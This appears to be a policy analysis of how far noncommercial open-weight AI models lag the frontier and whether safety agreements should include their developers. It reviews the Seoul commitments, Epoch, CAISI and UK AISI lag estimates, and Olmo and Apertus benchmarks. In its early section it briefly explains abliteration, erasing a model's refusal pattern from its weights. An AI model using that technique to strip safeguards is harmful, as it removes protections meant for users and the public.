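# Whether Noncommercial Open AI Models Lag Too Far Behind the Frontier to Matter for Coordination

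## Noncommercial open developers and the argument for ignoring them

Most of the strongest AI models come from companies that sell access to them. Nonprofits, universities and state-funded institutes also train language models, and they usually give them away. Since 2023 the companies have made a series of joint promises about how they will handle dangerous models, several at the urging of governments. Few noncommercial developers have joined. Whether their absence matters depends largely on how capable their models are, and a common view is that the models are too weak to matter.

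### Open models, the frontier and training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model is either available only through the developer's service or not released at all.

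A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data, the code and the recipe. The weights alone are enough to run and modify the model, while the data and the recipe let someone with enough computers rebuild it or build a bigger one the same way. EPFL's *Apertus* describes a fully open Swiss model whose developers released the datasets, the source code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

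Publishing weights is irreversible. The developer cannot recall copies from other people's machines or watch what they do with them, and users can strip out safeguards by further training or by editing the weights directly. (One editing method, abliteration, finds the internal pattern that goes with refusing a request and erases it.)

The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date. Companies hold some of their best models back, so this report sometimes refers to the public frontier, which excludes unreleased models. A group's lag is the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and that group reaching it.

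Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads. The 6 has a simple origin. As the model reads one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so 4 more. Take an invented model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² comes to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Many large models are not dense and use only a fraction of their parameters on each token; for those, only the active fraction counts. The rule also leaves out failed runs and small experiments, which can use up a good part of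 a developer's computing budget.

### Who the noncommercial developers are

In this report, a noncommercial developer is a nonprofit, university or state-funded institute that trains and releases models without depending on sales.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit whose fully open model families include Olmo for language and Molmo for images and video. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI* project page, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia support its work on models for science. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 and later became a nonprofit research institute.

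The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. Marin, at Stanford, runs its training experiments in public, including the ones that fail. LLM360, a project of the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, publishes training data and checkpoints alongside its K2 models, which are unrelated to Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

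States fund the rest more directly. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, including Falcon 180B (2023). Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the InternLM and Intern-S1 series. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed nonprofit, is known for the early Wu Dao models. EuroLLM, a consortium of European universities and companies, uses EU money and supercomputers to build models for all the EU's official languages.

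Some developers are hard to classify as commercial or noncommercial. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, belongs with the commercial developers, although it grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and papers on its GLM models credit the company and university jointly. The Hindu named Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi among Z.ai's backers in 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) placed it third in market share among the Chinese firms that supply language models to other businesses. Classifying models by the institutions listed on their papers could put GLM under academia, and this would matter a lot because GLM-5.3 is among the strongest open-weight models.

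So do companies that governments pay, or supply with computing power, to build a national model. India has supported Sarvam AI this way, and South Korea has supported several firms, including Upstage and SK Telecom. Public money covers part of their costs, but they depend on sales. The line between state and commercial developers is least clear in Abu Dhabi, where TII is an arm of the state and G42 is a company with state investors.

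A developer can give away its weights and still be commercial. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral AI have published weights while selling services built on the same models. Nvidia publishes weights and much of its training data, and it gains when people buy its chips to run those models.

### The agreements and their signatories

An agreement here means any joint commitment by developers to limit, delay or set conditions on training or releasing models. The best-known example is the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea brokered for a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they measure severe risks and when they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below that threshold.

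The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 signatories to the Seoul commitments, including TII, and describes them all as companies. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, welcomed the commitments and said in the same statement that TII would continue to open-source its language models. Four more companies joined in February 2025, which MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai. TII is the only noncommercial developer among the 20 signatories, and the only exception to the general impression that such developers stand wholly outside the commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory is nearly a second exception. It did not sign, but in 2025 it published a similar type of risk-management framework with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

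TII's signature may commit it to less than it appears to. The Seoul promises concern frontier AI, which, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, means general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, this definition excludes any model well behind the leaders, so a developer could sign, keep releasing such models as before, and break no promise.

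The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, keeps laggards from joining. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023 and said it was open to other organisations developing frontier models (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's announcements record no other new member from then until February 2026. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a member firm must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Ai2 or EPFL would probably fail the capability test, regardless of their safety reviews.

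Exclusion has a practical drawback. *FMF Information Sharing* summarises an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities peculiar to frontier AI. A university that discovers such a capability late, in its own model, is not part of that exchange.

More agreements followed in the autumn of 2026, and nearly all the named participants were again companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. That same month, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, three of those six were planning their own standards body, modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. In *UK secures latest AI safety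 pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse names only large companies as signatories of December's Dumfries House Principles.

The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 deserves a closer look because it touches open weights directly. Under the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models acknowledge the risk that comes from removing safeguards, abliteration included, and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open-weight development. The official list has nine companies and no noncommercial model developer. (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies, adding Sakana AI, and noted that LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit safety organisation, was among the research groups supporting the declaration.)

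Hugging Face, one of the nine, hosts Apertus and many other open models. The declaration's duties apply to developers, not hosts, so Hugging Face has not promised to police what others upload. But it distributes models from institutes that have not signed, and the other signatories may be able to reach those institutes through it.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for leaving noncommercial developers out of agreements runs like this:

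1. Their models lag far behind the frontier.
2. The lag will last or grow, because budgets cause it and noncommercial budgets will not catch up.
3. A developer that far behind cannot weaken an agreement. By the time its model has a dangerous capability, the signatories will have released that capability themselves or had time to prepare for it.
4. If such a developer could weaken an agreement, companies that publish open models would do so first, since they are closer to the frontier.

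Therefore leaving noncommercial developers out costs nothing.

Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion only if all three hold. Premise 4 is a fallback that might be enough to establish the conclusion on its own. Because of the word "nothing," the argument as stated cannot tolerate exceptions, such as one well-funded state institute that catches up for a few months. A weaker claim that the loss is small could tolerate them.

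Premise 1 needs figures for noncommercial developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of the best open-weight models behind closed ones at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. Those figures reflect models from companies such as Z.ai and do not measure the lag of Ai2 or the Swiss AI Initiative.

Premise 3 depends largely on what the signatories have promised. If they agree to hold each new model back for six months of testing, an outsider two years behind does not undermine the agreement. But the most serious Seoul promise, not to deploy a model whose risks nobody can bring below the threshold, has no end date, so an outsider with any finite lag will eventually match the withheld model. A model can also do damage without being at the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that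 had been published, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

The strength of premise 4 depends on who has signed. Z.ai, Mistral AI, MiniMax and 01.ai all publish open weights and are on the Seoul list. Z.ai and Mistral AI joined at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list. While capable companies like these remain outside an agreement, one of them would plausibly disrupt it before any university could. If an agreement included them all, noncommercial developers would be the remaining outsiders.

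### Who holds the view and who disputes it

Published proposals tend to contain only part of this argument. Among leading developers, Anthropic comes closest to premises 1 and 3 in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), where its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei spoke favorably of industry proposals for "exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and academia, entirely". The exemption depends on capability, not legal form, so a university that built a strong enough model would lose it. This position is more careful than the four-premise argument because it does not need premise 2. If the lag closed, the testing rule would start to apply.

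Amodei's plan for slowing AI development is similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: frontier companies admit outside evaluators, frontier companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. Noncommercial developers have no part in these steps unless a government brings them in. The sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), described Anthropic as a long-time advocate of risk assessment for commercially released models. Taken literally, that phrase would not cover weights a university gives away.

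*America First*, an essay prompted by Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, gives a different reason for ignoring followers. Developers who trail the leaders borrow from them, partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American companies slowed down, open models elsewhere would probably slow down too. On this view, followers' progress depends partly on the leaders, so an agreement among the leaders would also slow developers who never signed it. The essay bases this on one researcher's rough estimate of how much Kimi K3 benefited from American models, and Moonshot is a commercial developer. How far the argument applies to noncommercial developers such as Ai2 or TII depends on how much they borrow.

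On the other side, Carnegie Endowment called the near-absence of Chinese firms at Seoul a substantial limitation, since an agreement is worth less without one of the two countries that matter most for frontier development. A defender of the four premises could accept this argument, because it supports taking outsiders seriously only if they are near the frontier. Amodei makes a point that is harder for a defender to accept, in the same statement that welcomes the academic exemption. He says open weights may carry more risk than closed models of equal ability, because guardrails are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. Open weights therefore remain available permanently even if they are released late.

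Many companies would also leave open developers alone, but because they think those developers matter a great deal. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories to a July 2026 letter that Microsoft organised in defence of open-weight models. The signatories argue that a broad community of researchers can examine such models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

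The noncommercial developers have not claimed that their importance depends on matching the frontier either. Martin Jaggi of EPFL presented Apertus as a blueprint for how others can develop trustworthy models. Premise 3 concerns what a released model can do by itself, but a published recipe can also help a better-funded developer build a stronger model.

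## How far open models lag closed ones

Premise 1 is about noncommercial developers, but nearly every published figure for lag covers open-weight models in general. Recent figures range from three to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the evaluators tested and how they measured the lag.

### Lag and score gap

Suppose every model has a score on one scale. On a given date, let F be the highest score of any model released so far, and O the highest score of any open-weight model. The score gap is F − O points. The lag is the time since a model first scored at least O. On the day an open model sets a new high score for open models, the lag is how long open models took to reach that score after the frontier did. The lag then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

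The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the scale cited most often. The research institute Epoch AI fits a statistical model to results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, to give each AI model a single score. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other models are scored relative to those two. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models have gained about 6 points a year.

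The table applies the two definitions to Epoch AI's scores for models released up to early August 2026. Each row shows an open-weight model that set a new record for open models when it was released. The calculation ignores the scores' margins of error.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | Score gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
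| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

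Between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.6, the lag fell from 6.7 months to 5.0 while the score gap rose from 4.2 points to 7.6. Open models were catching up in time but falling behind in score, because the frontier had sped up and each month of lag was worth more points. DeepSeek-V2 had the opposite pattern, a small score gap and a long lag. The frontier had barely moved since the original GPT-4 came out, so in May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 was only 3 points short of the best model even though it scored below GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old.

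Lag is the better measure of how much time a delayed release would gain, while the score gap is more useful for choosing between two models today.

### Epoch AI's estimate of four months

The four-month figure comes from an analysis covering 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI did the following:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that day.
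2. Look back through the models that successively held the overall record, and find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of these daily counts.

Step 2 needs a statistical test because every ECI score is an estimate. Epoch uses a method called bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws benchmark results at random from the real set, with replacement, so that some results appear twice and others drop out, and refits the whole index to each new set. This gives each model a range of scores. Epoch counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the old record holder in at least 5% of the samples. It always compares two scores from the same sample. A sample with many mathematics tests, for example, can push both models' scores the same way, and comparing within the sample cancels the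 shared part of the error.

The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch also gives a stricter version, which counts an open model as caught up only when the best estimate of its score is higher than the closed model's. That raises the lag to six months.

At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart and came out eight and a half months apart. The headline figure is four months mostly because of the 5% rule, which counts an open model as level with an older closed model that it probably falls short of, if the data leave a modest chance that it is not behind. On average, the rule shortens the lag by two months, or a little over 2 points. It doesn't affect the score gap, which is a plain subtraction. The remaining difference, between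 six months and seven, is small enough to come from the frontier's uneven steps and from applying a pace averaged over almost two years to five particular months.

The choice of rule can roughly halve Kimi K2.6's measured lag. In the scores Epoch used in May, K2.6 had 151.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so under the strict rule K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. The next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, had only 154.2 points and kept the record until 5 February 2026. If K2.6 beats GPT-5.2 Pro in one sample out of twenty, its lag at release drops to less than two and a half months.

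Six months seems the better central estimate of the lag in early 2026. The 5% rule identifies only the most recent frontier model that the best open model might plausibly have matched, and it resolves almost every doubt in the open model's favor.

The scores also change when Epoch refits the index to include newer models. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the May scores and by 10.7 points in the scores Epoch published later in the summer, though neither model had changed. That 2.9-point shift is almost as wide as the whole interval of 7 to 11.

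Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was a lag of three months (3.5 before rounding) for the period since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The rise from three months to four does not establish a trend, because the ranges are too wide and Epoch changed how it averaged. In October it averaged over score levels, measuring how much later open models reached each one. In May it averaged over days, which gives more weight to long waits between open releases. The earlier period also includes part of 2024 when the lag nearly disappeared, because Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

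### Government tests and single-skill tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the best American models, although K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

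CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

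CAISI and Epoch agree about V4 Pro. CAISI put it eight months behind, and Epoch's scores place it just below GPT-5, which makes it eight and a half months behind by the strict rule. Epoch's four-month figure is for whichever open model was best, and on Epoch's scale Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was ahead of V4 Pro that April.

The next leading open model lagged less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out in June. In cyber skills, CAISI rated it level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

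The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found similar lags in cyber skills using two tests. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older at every level of difficulty. The second was a simulated company network that a model has to break into through a long chain of steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests and because a model may get stuck for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to sustain long tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

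In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind closed models on cyber skills. The newer model showed no obvious improvement on UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months. In September, Epoch had found open models about seven months behind on a very different skill, understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a large difference in ability.

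Open models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 pairs of models. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark, such as 40%, and an open model passing the same score.

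### After Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and interfaces in tests by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Until then, American officials had taken comfort from estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag.

On Epoch's scores, Moonshot's K3 nearly halved the lag between open models and the frontier in one day. The day before its launch, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which was 7.9 months and 10.5 points behind the frontier. K3 scored 157.3 points, 5.2 fewer than Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's score on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind at launch.

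K3's cyber skills were less impressive. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the leading American models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

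GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Moonshot likewise released K3 on its own service first and planned to publish the weights eleven days later. Strictly, an open-weight model's lag should run until people can download it, which increases K3's lag from 4.4 months to 4.7.

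### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about the trend, that the lag halves from one era of language models to the next. They identify three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and choose benchmarks to suit each. They measure the lag as the time open models took to match the closed model that began the era. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era, from OpenAI's o1-preview to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and 4.8 months in the agent era, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

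Using benchmarks from the right period is sensible, since old tests become too easy to separate good models from better ones. But the halving of the lag rests on only three eras, so changing the model that starts one of them can remove the pattern. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent era with Opus 4.5 because users found it the first reliable agent. On their own benchmarks, however, GPT-5.2 did better, and open models took six months to pass it, whereas halving the earlier lag of 8.5 months would give about four. On Epoch's scale, Opus 4.5 was not at the frontier, since Gemini 3 Pro had come out six days earlier and scored 3 points higher, and K2.6 never reached that score.

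Other evidence conflicts on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a cyber lag of six to ten months, so four to seven months is an improvement. But in the comparison across 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The ECI table fits neither trend well. Its lag was about a month when R1 came out, almost seven months that November, and 4.4 months when K3 appeared. A handful of releases produced all of these changes, and the lag on any one day depends a good deal on how long ago the last strong open model came out, so I would not extrapolate in either direction.

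### Sources of error

Developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which makes the scores overstate the models' ability. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, but CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, found it level with models eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both under three months old at the time. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

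Open models probably lag further on private tests partly because those tests are harder, not only because the questions are secret. Many public tests are now too easy to show much of a lag. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a hard public test of hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Bad hosting can also make open models look worse than they are, since evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may configure them badly. This doesn't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores.

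In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the American ones do, but thinks it would be badly wrong to attribute their success to that. Epoch accepts that relying on public tests probably makes it underestimate the lag. The private test results suggest that the underestimate could be as much as four months, though nobody has separated the effect of tuning models to public tests from the effect of test difficulty.

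Every estimate here compares open models with closed models that evaluators could test, so unreleased models are left out. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also suppose that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If Mythos was already as strong as Fable 5 then, the true frontier passed Kimi K3's level in mid-February instead of on 5 March, and K3's lag grows from 4.4 months to 5.0. Unreleased models can distort the score gap much more than the time lag. If a company privately has a far better model today, the true score gap is wider, but the time lag is longer only if the company's private models also passed the open model's level before any released model did.

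The measured lag depends on the choice of tasks. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed it on Epoch's scale after 4.3 months. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, open models took 8.5 months to match it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that no open model had caught up with the o1 models after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that require a model to work out the properties of unfamiliar data. It also reported that open models had earlier needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

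A general index averages over differences between skills. Lambert expects open models to struggle most in newer areas such as law, accounting and health care, where training data are private and good tests barely exist. If he is right, an index built from existing benchmarks understates the lag in those areas. For agreements about dangerous capabilities, the relevant lag is the one in the particular skill they cover, which can differ from the general figure. K3, for example, is strong in general but much weaker at exploiting software flaws.

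All the main estimates measure the lag backward, by how old the closed models are that match today's best open model. Someone planning for the release of a dangerous model wants to know when open models will match today's best closed model, which nobody can observe yet. At the start of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was almost two months old and no open model had reached its score.

Measuring the lag backward and forward gives the same answer only if open and closed models improve at the same pace. Suppose the score gap is 8 points, the frontier gains 14 points a year and open models gain 10. The frontier passed the open models' current score 8 ÷ 14 of a year ago, or 6.9 months, but open models will need 8 ÷ 10 of a year, or 9.6 months, to reach today's frontier. If open models improved faster than closed ones, the forward figure would be shorter. Averaging only the catch-ups that have already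 happened does not solve this, because it leaves out the closed models that are still unmatched, which may take the longest.

### The companies behind the figures

Five companies made all the open-weight models in the ECI table: DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The CAISI and UK AISI results are for models from three of the same companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so none of these figures measures how far noncommercial models lag.

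Epoch estimates how far open models lag closed ones using only the best open-weight model on each day, so a release from Ai2 or the Swiss AI Initiative would affect the estimate only if it took the lead. If every noncommercial developer had stopped publishing in January 2026, the estimate for that spring would still have been four months.

The best noncommercial open model cannot score higher than the best open model of any kind. Its lag behind closed models is therefore at least as long, when both lags are measured on the same scale and at the same date.

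## How far noncommercial models lag

Nobody publishes a regular estimate of the lag for noncommercial models. Epoch AI, the usual source for open models, hardly covers them. In its May 2026 table of ECI scores, the only clearly noncommercial models with a score are TII's older Falcons. Ai2's Olmo models, Apertus, and BLOOM (a multilingual model that an international research collaboration published in 2022) have none. Epoch credits GLM-4.6 partly to Tsinghua University, but the model's developer, Z.ai, is a company.

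Epoch AI's rules explain much of the omission. Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and it concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reply on Epoch's behalf describes coverage of smaller models as "spottier".

The main alternative is the Intelligence Index, which averages the results of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis runs itself on new models. The current version also has gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3.1 32B Thinkの知能、性能、料金の分析* gives no index score for Ai2's best reasoning model and notes that it has no public API (a service through which outsiders can send it questions). The same is true of the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus, according to the firm's *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析*. Some developers pay the firm to test their models. MBZUAI did so for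 its K2 Think model before launch, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index are comparable only within one version, because the firm keeps replacing the tests. *AA Intelligence Index* (MEO Advisors, 2026), a copy of the index, listed the commercial open model MiniMax M3 at 54.7 points on 7 June 2026. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 44 on version 4.1. Most of the estimates below therefore rely on individual benchmarks.

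### Olmo 3.1, worked in full

Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 12 December 2025. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* reproduces ten results from Artificial Analysis, and three of them are useful for dating the model:

1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3.1 scored 59.1%. Anthropic had reported 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. The lag is 17.7 months.
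2. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, it scored 77.3%. OpenAI reported 79.2% for o1, which it had released in full on 17 December 2024. The lag is 11.8 months. (The competition took place after o1 came out, so OpenAI ran that test later.)
3. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, it scored 69.5%. There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard* lists 79.4% for Grok 3, from February 2025. An earlier closed model may also have passed 69.5%, so the lag is at least ten months.

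The noncommercial models were ten to eighteen months behind the frontier at release. The best commercial open model of that autumn, Kimi K2 Thinking, was under seven months behind when it came out.

The spread follows from how Ai2 trained the model. Reasoning models improved much faster at competition mathematics than at recalling scientific facts, so a small reasoning model scores like a recent model on AIME but like an older one on GPQA. Epoch's scale gives a rough idea of the score gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and o1 about 143, and Olmo 3.1 would fall somewhere between them. GPT-5.2 Pro, released a day before Olmo 3.1, had 154.

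Olmo 3.1 also scored 0% on a test of long documents, on a hard set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench Hard, and on τ²-Bench, where a model must use software tools to help a simulated customer. A zero can't show how far behind a model is, because every older model that also fails gets the same score. It may also reflect a missing feature, such as support for calling tools, more than a lack of skill. But Olmo 3.1 had not begun to catch up on these tests of independent work, which are closer than school mathematics to what agreements about dangerous models cover. The zeros also lower its overall score, which was 13.9 in LLMBase's copy of the index. That copy appears to come from version 4.0. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported that GPT-5.2 led with 50 when that version launched.

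The choice of test software also affects scores. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3.1, run on the Swiss developers' own system, scored 78.8% on AIME 2025, close to the other figure, but only 39.7% on GPQA. Their version of GPQA may have contained different questions, and the paper warns that standard test software can cut off a reasoning model's answer or fail to find it. Taken at face value, the 39.7% would put Olmo 3.1 at least 21 months behind, since Claude 3 Opus had passed 50% in March 2024.

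All these figures measure the lag on the day of release. Ai2 (2026) announced no successor to Olmo 3.1 between August and November 2026, and Xu and colleagues still used it as Ai2's entry that October. If Olmo 3.1 is still Ai2's best general model, Ai2 is now 22 to 30 months behind.

### Apertus and EuroLLM

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It trained the original Apertus models further, using two trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version, and added the ability to process images and sound. Xu and colleagues compared Apertus 1.5 only with other open models, so estimating how far it lags behind closed models requires an intermediate step.

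Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model of the same size released in December 2024, is a good intermediate point for comparing Apertus 1.5 70B with the frontier. It beat Apertus on 17 of the 19 tests in the main comparison, including one on Switzerland, where Llama scored 74.2% and Apertus 69.8%. Meta presented Llama 3.3 70B as roughly equal to its much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Closed models passed the 405B's level on Epoch's scale in June 2024, so Apertus 1.5 70B was at least 25 months behind the frontier when it came out.

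GPT-4 marks the other end of the range. At its launch in March 2023, OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 92% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Apertus scored 76.5% and 85%, and its lag on those two tests is 40 months. Apertus had passed the original GPT-4 in programming and harder mathematics. Its optional reasoning mode raised its score on one set of mathematics problems from 64.0% to 73.6%, though Llama 3.3 scored 75.0% on the same problems without one. On GPQA, Apertus scored 32.1%, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, so that score is almost no help in estimating how far it lags.

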